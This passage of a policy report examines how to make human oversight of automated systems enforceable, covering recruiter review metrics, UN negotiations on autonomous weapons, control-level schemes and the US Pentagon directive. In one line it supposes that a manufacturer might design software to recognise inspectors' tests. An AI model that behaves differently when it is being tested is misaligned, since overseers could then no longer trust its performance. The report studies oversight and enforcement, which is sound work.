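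Another reply is that checking individual decisions is only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into three kinds: real-time, systemic and compliance. In its hiring example, software transcribes applicants' interviews and evaluates their answers, but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. A recruiter can ignore the evaluation and assess an applicant independently. Those responsible for systemic oversight can warn the recruiters or stop the software, and the compliance team can also suggest how to make it fairer.

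This answers part of Green's objection well. A recruiter who sees ten applicants a week is unlikely to notice that people with a certain accent get lower scores, but someone comparing 10,000 results could. The approach also moves towards Green's own proposal, since it relies less on one person's judgment at the moment of decision. But in the example, staff intervene at their own discretion. An authority would have more to enforce if the company had to investigate whenever one group's transcription error rate was, say, twice another's.

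### Precise rules that people can meet without control

Regulators may prefer precise, easily measured requirements, such as a click or a minimum viewing time, because they avoid arguments about whether oversight is "effective". However, people can meet these requirements without exercising any control.

Suppose a law requires a recruiter to view every automated rejection for at least 30 seconds and then click to confirm or reverse it. The software rejects 400 applicants in a week, and 20 of these rejections are wrong. Recruiter A opens the files in separate tabs, leaves the desk, and later confirms every rejection without reading the files. Recruiter B spends ten seconds on each of 300 clear cases and four minutes on each of the other 100.

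| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches of the 30-second rule | 0 | 300 |
| Wrong rejections reversed | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Recruiter A has always complied with the law without exercising any control, while Recruiter B has broken it 300 times despite doing the work it was meant to require. Raising the minimum time to two minutes would only make Recruiter A wait longer. Software that checked for mouse movements would make cheating harder, but someone can move a mouse without thinking about an applicant.

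*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development, recommends measures that are harder to satisfy without actually reviewing the machine's output. An organisation can insert known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. It can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. It can compare how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong, since a reviewer who never overrides a fallible machine is not really reviewing it.

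Comparing a reviewer's disagreement rate with the machine's error rate requires enough cases. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a reviewer who confirms 20 decisions in a row has probably done nothing wrong. But the chance that 300 decisions are all correct is only about 5 per cent, so a reviewer who confirms all 300 deserves a closer look.

If Recruiter B catches 12 of 20 inserted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent. If she catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53 to 67 per cent. The test files should resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them, and the test should not put a real applicant's chance of a job at risk. It must also count unnecessary interventions, as with the hit rate for the firefighting robot's operator.

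A catch rate is a proxy too, but it is much closer to the law's purpose. One workable approach would be to combine a broad duty of effective oversight with a technical standard or official guidance that sets a minimum catch rate for each common use. The broad duty would still apply to a company that passed the catch-rate test and then gave its reviewers ten times as much work.

### Direct and indirect control

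Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two kinds of human control. *Direct control* depends on what a person can do while the system is running. The person may operate it continuously, or may only be able to intervene and override it, sometimes from a distance. *Indirect control* depends on how far the system's design and testing let people trust its performance. It can include ethical guidance for situations such as unavoidable crashes.

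An inspector can easily verify that an override exists, but it is much harder to verify that someone can use it in time. Firlej and Taeihagh describe two weapons that choose specific targets after a human has set the initial parameters. Nobody can override Weapon A, while the operator of Weapon B has very little time to veto an attack. If the operator has two seconds and a competent person needs five, Weapon B has an override but almost no more human control than Weapon A. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests treating actions that happen too fast for a person to veto as autonomous and setting limits for them in advance instead of queuing them for human approval.

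The American state laws on automated vehicles that Firlej and Taeihagh reviewed, current to 2018, had a similar weakness. Illinois and Connecticut required someone in the driver's seat who was prepared to take control, but didn't specify which tasks that person had to perform or when. California allowed remote operators to monitor several cars and required a two-way communication link. An inspector can test the link, but an operator's ability to help also depends on how many cars they monitor. Suppose one operator monitors ten cars, and each needs help for one minute in every hour, at random. When one car needs help, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine needs it too.

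Indirect control is easier to verify in depth, provided that the system doesn't change. An authority can run thousands of tests in stated conditions, and the software's performance won't decline with repetition or improve because an inspector is present, although a manufacturer might design it to recognise the tests. But a vague exception could defeat even a fairly detailed duty by allowing officials to waive the tests altogether. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons allowed waivers in cases of "urgent military operational need", a term it didn't define.

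A regulator should therefore start with indirect control, and give credit for direct control only to the extent that tests with people show it works. Suppose a system makes ten dangerous errors in 1,000 decisions and the legal limit is five. If reviewers see all ten and catch 60 per cent, four remain and the system passes. That result holds only for those reviewers at that workload, so the approval should lapse if the company halves their number. A system that makes four errors without review could pass on its performance alone, but someone would still have to be answerable for those errors.

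## Human control in the negotiations on autonomous weapons

A parliament can pass a law with a vague duty of human oversight and leave a regulator to fill in the detail. No such regulator exists for weapons, so states have to agree on the wording themselves and then apply it mainly to their own armed forces. They have tried to do this under the UN convention on conventional weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

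States held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the timeline in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. Much of the group's effort since then has gone into finding a phrase for human control that everyone can accept.

### How the phrase changed

One of the guiding principles the parties endorsed in 2019 is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, observe that the consensus goes no further, because even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it should require. The principle also requires human responsibility but not human control, so a state could comply just by naming a commander to answer for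 each attack.

Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted states to require "meaningful human control", a phrase the ICRC was still using in November 2026. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from its defence policy.

The choice could matter in court. Suppose a commander spends an hour studying a stretch of coast, then launches a drone that will spend up to two hours searching it for missile launchers. The radio link fails after 20 minutes, which the planners knew might happen. Refugees then arrive on the coast road, and nobody can call the drone back.

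If the law requires meaningful human control, an investigator can ask directly whether two hours was too long to leave the drone searching with an unreliable link. Under the American phrase, "appropriate human judgment", the commander can point to the hour of study, and that question matters only as evidence of how good the commander's judgment was. Lost links are a common enough worry that *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research staff, has a section on them.

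In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. By December 2025 the *Rolling Text* (2025) referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and "context-appropriate" lets the required amount vary with the circumstances.

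In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the compromise meant, according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025). But that same week, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, more than 70 states had taken that position, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

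The wording changed again before the group finished. On the day the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", and the American delegate used the same words the following week. In this order, "human" clearly describes the judgment but not necessarily the control. A government could argue that a timer or a geographical limit in the weapon's software supplies the control, if a person exercised judgment when setting it. Italy's delegate referred to human judgment and control exercised "directly or indirectly", which leaves room for that argument.

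| Phrase | Who supports it | Legal difference it could make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control | Article 36, the ICRC and other campaigners for a treaty | Could forbid a weapon that existing law allows, if people have too little control over it |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Someone must exercise judgment, but need not be able to intervene after launch |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The chair, as a compromise | Requires both, in amounts that depend on the situation |
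| Control and human judgment | All parties, in the 2026 report | Requires what is needed to comply with the law of armed conflict |

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

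Article 36 had instead suggested defining these weapons as ones that have some autonomy and lack the necessary forms of human control. Under that definition, nobody could have classified a weapon without first settling how much control is necessary. Paragraph 25 separates the two questions, so an inspector could decide that a weapon is autonomous and then ask whether people have enough control over it.

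The description still leaves unclear which components count as part of a weapon system. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the final text covers components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, explains why the change matters for networks in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program checks it and whichever weapon is available attacks. The combination may differ from one attack to the next. A radar that belongs to no particular weapon could become part of an autonomous weapon system just because it can feed data to one. The chair told delegates that the new wording means much the same as the old, but Sari doubts this. If he is right, commanders may not know in advance which machines they are supposed to control.

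The sensor-fused shell is another hard case. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding that a weapon can still fit the description when its users choose a category of targets and let the weapon pick among them. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation.

A commander who fires the shell into an area where any armoured vehicle might appear would therefore be using an autonomous weapon. A commander who fires it at a tank column that scouts have already identified might not be, although the shell is the same. This is hard to reconcile with another of the chair's statements, that what matters is what a system can do.

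### The paragraphs on control

The main rule on control is in paragraph 36, which in the July 2026 draft required human judgement and control and listed four measures for putting them into practice. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep that level of detail.

They kept only part of it. Delegates discussed the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, which is recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the loss of some measures on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also expressed disappointment, but called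 the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

According to the chair's summary, the final report requires control and human judgment *to ensure compliance* with the law that applies in armed conflict. It also specifies how people exercise them and lists supporting measures. The measures for reducing risk are based on a further requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. This resembles the tracing condition's requirement that someone understand the system's capabilities.

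Türkiye put several interpretations on the record before the report was adopted. It understood that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human has already authorised. Self-protection could be a large exception, since it might cover shooting down an incoming missile or firing at the people who launched it.

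The table puts the four questions of enforceability to the report.

| Question | What the report offers | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound? | Nobody yet, since the elements are not binding; a future instrument would mainly bind states | Duties for particular officials and manufacturers |
| What conduct or property? | Control and human judgment, with some measures for exercising them | Agreement on whether someone must be able to intervene after launch |
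| What threshold? | Whatever compliance with existing law requires | A separate minimum for control |
| What evidence of breach? | Measures on testing, responsibility and accountability | Technical details of the tests, and a way to make accountability work in practice |

The group's answer on the threshold has the largest consequences. It works for some clear cases, because a commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit can't take the precautions the law requires. But it makes control a means of obeying other rules instead of a duty in its own right. In the farmer's case, an approved weapon mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle even though the commander has taken the precautions the procedure requires. If those precautions satisfy the law, the commander has enough control under the group's threshold, even if nobody can explain the attack to the farmer's family.

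Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities, so it would do little to constrain them even if it became binding. They also call for continuous legal review of weapons that undergo material changes. France listed such reviews among the subjects that the report leaves out, along with limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. These omissions are serious because a weapon may have changed since the people in charge of it studied it.

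### The Red Cross's alternative

The ICRC's proposal relies more on rules about particular weapons and uses than on the phrase "human control". It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The July draft already included a version of the ban on unpredictable weapons, prohibiting the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft contained no ban on targeting people, so the ICRC proposed one. Its ban would cover any autonomous weapon designed or used to be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines uses similar words to define the mines it bans.

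The ICRC gives several reasons for this ban. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces might also adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

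Simpson and Müller's argument implies that a weapon should be legal if it puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would. This is a fair objection to the first reason, which depends on how well machines can recognise a surrender. It is a weaker objection to the others, because a more accurate weapon could appeal even more to a criminal or a repressive police force.

The ICRC would also allow autonomous attacks only on *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets because of how someone uses them. In the ICRC's example, an army borrows a civilian bus to carry troops but returns it to normal service before the strike. A weapon programmed to hit that bus would kill civilians, whereas a tank is very unlikely to stop being a military object while the weapon is on its way. An earlier draft contained this limit, but the July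 draft did not.

| Part of the proposal | What an inspector could check | What would remain difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Test results for the conditions of use | Deciding how much uncertainty is too much |
| Ban on targeting people | Sensors, target profiles and how the weapon is triggered | A software update could add people to the targets |
| Only military objectives by nature | The list of permitted targets | A tractor may still resemble an armoured vehicle |
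| Limits on area, duration and scale | Mission settings and logs | Choosing suitable limits for each situation |

These rules are more precise than a general duty of control. A ban on targeting people would prohibit the machine in Sparrow's example, which bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The rules would not have saved the farmer, because that weapon was designed to attack armoured vehicles and attacked him in error. Under these rules, fewer cases would require someone to decide whether control was adequate, but some still would.

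The September report didn't settle the matter, and the ICRC's law and policy blog returned to it on 3 December. The post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the report. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution. Løvold (2026) cites this vote as evidence of broad support for international controls in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the conference needed consensus, whereas UN resolutions of this kind need only a majority.

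Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. A protocol is a treaty attached to the convention, and it binds the states that accept it. Seven countries wanted to move faster, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

Schialer's proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The wording then became steadily weaker:

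| When | Proposed task |
| --- | --- |
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
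| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

According to Løvold, Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The expert group now has a mandate to work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The legal news site Jurist reports that states will decide only after drafting it whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

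Accounts of the failure differ on who was to blame. Løvold and Jurist hold both Russia and the United States responsible, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, mentions Russian objections. These accounts are compatible if the United States helped weaken the text during the week and Russia made the final objections.

The next table combines statements from the September preparatory meeting with reports from the conference.

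| State or group | View of the law | Preferred next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Existing law is sufficient, and each state should choose its own forms of human control | Further discussion |
| United States | Experts should clarify how existing law applies | Several more years of expert work, leading to voluntary norms |
| China | The convention should keep developing rules for new technologies | A mandate that everyone can accept |
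| India | The agreed elements are a strong foundation, but rules must not hold back legitimate research | Continued deliberation and exchange of national practice |
| United Kingdom | The work should stay grounded in humanitarian law | A new mandate with broad support |
| France | The report needs more detail on testing, modified weapons and accountability | Negotiations if possible, or another mandate that wins consensus |
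| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments | Negotiations |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New binding rules are necessary | Rapid negotiation of a protocol |

European states took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the campaign for a treaty, while Britain's September statement neither endorsed nor rejected binding rules. China's statement did not mention human control and was so brief that it is consistent with almost any outcome.

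A widely quoted count, made halfway through the conference, comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. As Jurist describes it, the count includes states that are only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument, so it overstates firm support. The Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, put the number pushing for a new law at more than 100. If all 98 states were parties to the convention, they would make up about 77 per cent of its members, but a single objection was enough to stop them.

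Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The choice between "negotiate" and "elaborate" may matter less in practice than the argument over it suggests, because Russia or the United States could have vetoed the final text under either word. Still, a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have helped the treaty's supporters, because the group could then have debated the content of binding rules instead of whether to have any.

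Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. This would free them from the veto, but the United States and Russia could decline to join. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks out of the convention because it feared this would deepen the divisions. A treaty among willing states could bind its members' armies and give them more precise rules, but it would not directly restrain the countries that opposed it.

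### Is it useful to leave the phrase undefined?

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof defended some vagueness in a 2016 essay, *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*. She argued that states could support the phrase partly because it was imprecise, and that an imprecise standard can adapt as technology changes. Existing humanitarian law would supply its minimum content, so nobody could use the phrase to excuse an attack that the law already forbids. Panama similarly said that states can't interpret the September report in a way that conflicts with the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

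In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for delegates, Roff and Moyes agreed that the phrase's details had been left open "so as to foster conversation and agreement", but argued that it was time to address them. Ten years later, states have agreed on a longer text, and Crootof's supporters could reasonably say it shows that the strategy of leaving details open is working. Delegates now have a common description of an autonomous weapon, which they previously lacked, and a requirement of control that even Russia accepted.

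The opposing view is that vague words only hide disagreement. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Türkiye had accepted the same report on the understanding that its words on control add nothing to existing law. Both governments can claim to support human control, although Austria wants new rules and Türkiye does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument.

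The ICRC's bus example shows how this disagreement could resurface. Suppose one state thinks control means careful planning before launch, while another thinks it includes the ability to call off an attack. Planners launch a weapon to destroy a bus carrying soldiers, but the bus returns to civilian service before the weapon arrives. If the planners checked everything they could, the first state may find that they had sufficient control, while the second may find that they didn't because nobody could stop the weapon. The shared phrase doesn't help the states decide who is right.

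Russia and the United States would avoid this problem by relying on existing humanitarian law. This position has some merit, because the law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. These duties fall on people, which implies that someone has to exercise judgment. The chair told Reuters in March 2026 that other states see gaps in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals rather than on machines (report carried by ThePrint).

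That fact alone doesn't prove there is a gap, because a person remains bound by the law when they use a machine. The stronger objection is that the existing rules don't specify how long a weapon may search without a working link or how well its user must understand it, so two commanders could give very different answers in good faith.

Courts can't be expected to define a phrase like "meaningful human control" through their rulings, as they did with careless driving, because few military attacks reach a judge and governments keep much of the evidence secret. States that choose a vague phrase therefore need another way to work out what it means.

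Some modest proposals could help. India wants the expert group to discuss how states apply the agreed elements at home, and the United States suggests that states voluntarily exchange information on how they implement their legal obligations. During the group's final session, UNIDIR ran four workshops on realistic combat scenarios, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The group could use its next two years to publish agreed answers to such cases, including the drone with the failed link. Where states disagreed, they could at least record whether the dispute was about the facts, the existing law or the amount of control they want.

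## Turning control over weapons into limits and procedures

An armed force can limit its own autonomous weapons without a treaty, but it needs to decide when a person must exercise control. That could be while planning an attack, just before the attack, or while the weapon is searching for a target.

### When someone has to decide

The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, so that the operator knows what is happening at the target at that time. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, quotes him as calling human involvement "a necessary, but not a sufficient requirement".

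Mark Roorda argued in 2015 that nobody needs to take part in the attack itself if commanders have followed a sound targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launch. If planners have watched an isolated ammunition depot for a week, another decision a minute before impact adds little. A late decision is more useful when the target is a mobile rocket launcher, which may have parked beside a school since the weapon took off. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this problem for the Dutch government's position, which also accepts control at the planning stage as sufficient.

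Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the attack in space or time. They also accept that military rules help make people responsible. But ordering commanders to assess a weapon doesn't make them able to do it, and there is a lot to assess. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists six matters for a general to consider, including whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately.

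A legislator could combine the two views by limiting how old the information behind an attack can be. The rule might require someone to check the target area no more than a day before a strike on a depot in the desert, but no more than a minute before a strike on a vehicle in a town. An inspector could then compare the time of the last check with the time of the strike, which is easier than deciding whether a decision was "near-time".

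Merel Ekelhof questions the assumption that one person has to hold all the control. As Calvert summarises her argument, military decisions are distributed across an organisation, and human control doesn't require a direct link with the weapon. For example, an analyst might identify a building as a headquarters, a lawyer might assess the likely civilian harm, a planner might choose the bomb, and a pilot might drop it without ever seeing the building.

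Ekelhof's view describes a modern air force more realistically than the image of a lone operator with a button. But if the programmers know a weapon's limits and only the commanders feel responsible for its use, the tracing condition still fails even though control is distributed. A rule based on this view would have to name who decides at each stage and make someone responsible for checking that the decisions fit together.

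### Rules for each weapon and place

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of control can suit every weapon. In any attack, they want people to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, remain open to criminal responsibility, and make the decisions about life and death themselves. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon does, where it does it and how it works. They therefore propose if-then rules that match these conditions to one of five levels of control, adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey.

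| Level | The machine | The person | When the scheme could allow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | Always |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | Planners have already chosen the target, or there are no civilians in the area |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches and can stop it | Defence against objects, such as missiles |
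| 5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission beforehand | Only if the area and time are so small that the choice is still clearly the person's |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A state may use a lower level of control only if the international community has agreed to an exception for that kind of weapon and use. Strict control therefore applies to any weapon or use the treaty doesn't mention, so a state can't avoid it by using a weapon that the negotiators never thought of.

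A ship's missile defence system is defensive, attacks objects and works at sea, where there are few civilians, so the scheme could allow Level 4. Suppose the ship detects four missiles 12 kilometres away, approaching together at 300 metres per second. They will arrive in 40 seconds. If an officer needs 15 seconds to check each one, the officer would have time to approve fire against only two at Level 3. At Level 4, the system fires at all four unless the officer stops it.

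With missiles travelling at 1,000 metres per second, the officer would have 12 seconds, too little time to check even one of them. The system would nominally be under Level 4 control but operate at Level 5. An enforceable rule would need to state how much time an officer needs for a veto to be usable. For very fast missiles, it might be more honest to allow Level 5 and control where and when the crew may switch the system on.

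The exception also covers only attacks on objects. If a piloted aircraft approaches, the officer needs more control, but may be relying on the ship's software to distinguish an aircraft from a missile. If the software misidentifies the aircraft as a missile, the officer may wrongly apply the exception.

A loitering drone circles over a town for hours and attacks vehicles that its software recognises as military. It is an offensive weapon, the vehicles have people in them, and there are civilians throughout the town. Loitering and learned recognition also make the drone's behaviour harder to predict, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count both as reasons for more control. None of the exceptions fits, so the default applies. The drone may suggest vehicles, but a person must choose which to attack.

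If the enemy jams the radio link, the drone may not attack at all. An army would have to accept that military disadvantage or use another weapon. The way the screen presents targets could also remove the difference between Levels 2 and 3. If the software rates one vehicle as 98 per cent likely to be a tank and the alternative as 3 per cent, the operator is approving a choice the machine has already made. An inspector would need to check what operators see as well as which button they press.

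Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that a military can operate under such a restriction. An early version always searched for its own targets, within an area that the operator had set. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let people select targets with a laser.

The scheme is much clearer than a general duty of control, but its strict default is workable only if states agree on exceptions. Until they approve the exception for missile defence, ships would have to defend themselves at Level 1 or 2. Navies would not accept that, so a treaty would need to include the main exceptions from the start. A government that disliked the treaty could then delay it by disputing each exception.

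### What a commander decides, and in what order

Kwik takes a different approach. He collected statements on meaningful human control that states, organisations and scholars made between 2013 and 2021, and arranged their common elements in the order in which a commander would deal with them:

1. **Awareness.** The commander learns how the weapon works, what the area is like, and how each would affect the other, including what the enemy might do to interfere.
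2. **Weaponeering.** The commander chooses a weapon, and may decide against an autonomous one.
3. **Context control.** The commander limits the targets, area and duration, and may keep a link for supervision.
4. **Prediction.** Knowledge of the weapon and the limits on it let the commander foresee its effects.
5. **Accountability.** If the attack breaks the law, the earlier steps help to show who knew and decided what.

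The order matters because a commander who hasn't learned that the weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles can't know that farmland should be off limits. Kwik also connects the steps to settings that a commander can change. One is whether the weapon keeps learning in the field, which may improve its performance but makes it less predictable.

Another possible limit is on how long the weapon searches. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a civilian vehicle enters the search area in any ten minutes. The chance is about 6 per cent over half an hour and about 21 per cent over two hours. A commander can reduce the risk by shortening the search, without improving the weapon's software.

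Kwik calls the decision whether to use the weapon "the ultimate form of human control". He quotes van den Boogaard and Roorda, who think a full capacity to make this decision can fully compensate for not understanding a weapon's effects. That is true of commanders who know they don't understand the effects, since they can leave the weapon in storage, but not of commanders who wrongly believe they understand them.

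Calvert objects that Kwik's framework concentrates on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon. The second point is fair, because Kwik deliberately excludes design, purchase and testing, which determine much of what a commander can later control. But the framework's central figure is the person who decides to deploy the weapon, and the operator appears only if there is a link.

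For the drone over the town, Kwik's framework would require the commander to study the drone, consider alternatives, and set limits on area and time. It wouldn't specify how strict those limits must be. Amoroso and Tamburrini do set a minimum, but they say less about how the commander should prepare. An armed force could use their levels as the threshold and record Kwik's steps for an inspector to examine afterwards.

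### The American directive

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. The Department of Defense reissued the policy, Directive 3000.09, on 25 January 2023 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). It binds the whole department, including the armed services and the combatant commands, but it is an internal order that the department can change. Firlej and Taeihagh note that the 2012 version didn't cover the rest of the government or systems for cyberspace operations.

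The directive's central standard requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate, but it adds more specific duties. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions. If the weapon can't complete an attack as its operators intended, it must stop or prompt a person for more input.

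The directive also treats some weapons more leniently than others. The 2012 version allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they didn't select people as targets. This is close to Level 4 for the ship. Senior officials must approve other autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies.

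Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 rewrite expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a decision flowchart and a working group to guide projects through it, but no major new limits. The flowchart probably makes compliance easier to check, since an auditor can follow a project through it and ask for the document behind each answer.

| Duty | What an inspector could check | What would remain difficult |
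| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow appropriate human judgment | Whether operators have the controls and information the design promises | How much judgment is appropriate |
| Test realistically | Test plans, conditions and results | Whether the tests resemble the next war |
| Stop or ask for input | The weapon's response when testers block or confuse it | A weapon that is wrong but confident won't ask |
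| Obtain senior approval | Signatures, dates and the reasons for any exemption | Whether the officials understood the weapon |
| Use the weapon with appropriate care | Training records, orders and mission logs | What a careful commander would have done |

Under the directive, the farmer's death, in which an approved weapon mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, would count as an "unintended engagement". In the 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the term includes damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations". An investigator could apply this definition without finding anyone at fault, so a rule requiring a report on every unintended engagement would be fairly easy to enforce. The reports would also give the department data on errors for which nobody could fairly be blamed.

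The biggest weakness is that the department writes the rule, applies it and decides whether to waive it. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that a weapon that fails a national review today could pass later because the policy has changed. That could now happen sooner, because on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

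The deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The duties in the table come from the earlier versions, and a new text could strengthen or weaken any of those duties.

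CSIS wants to go further and treat the software that connects finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. There is a good case for this. Suppose one program picks out vehicles in drone footage, another ranks them, and a third assigns a missile. If officials review only the missile, they may find nothing autonomous about it, even though software made every choice before launch.

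### What a supplier can demand

A company that supplies artificial intelligence could make human control a condition of sale, but this may achieve little if the buyer won't accept it. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use the Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

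NSPM-11 then restricted what other suppliers can do. Contracts must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, as quoted in LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

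The government has a serious reason for the clause, since a commander can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle. But the power to withdraw a model is also a supplier's quickest remedy if the army breaks a promise about human control. Without that power, the supplier would have to sue, probably with no access to the secret records that would prove the breach.

A supplier could still negotiate terms before signing a contract. To be enforceable, the terms would need to be more specific than a promise of "human control". They might say that the software may suggest targets but not start an attack, and that an auditor with security clearance will examine the logs every three months. The buyer would have to agree to these terms, so they are a poor substitute for a rule that binds the armed force itself.

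### Commanding the machine

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the demand for control is out of date because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. In their view, the human role shifts from control to command as machines become more capable, and the rules should change to reflect this.

Their model is *mission command*, an approach with roots in the Prussian army that many Western forces now follow. A leader states the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to carry it out. In the Australian doctrine they use, a commander keeps responsibility, authority and accountability while others perform the task.

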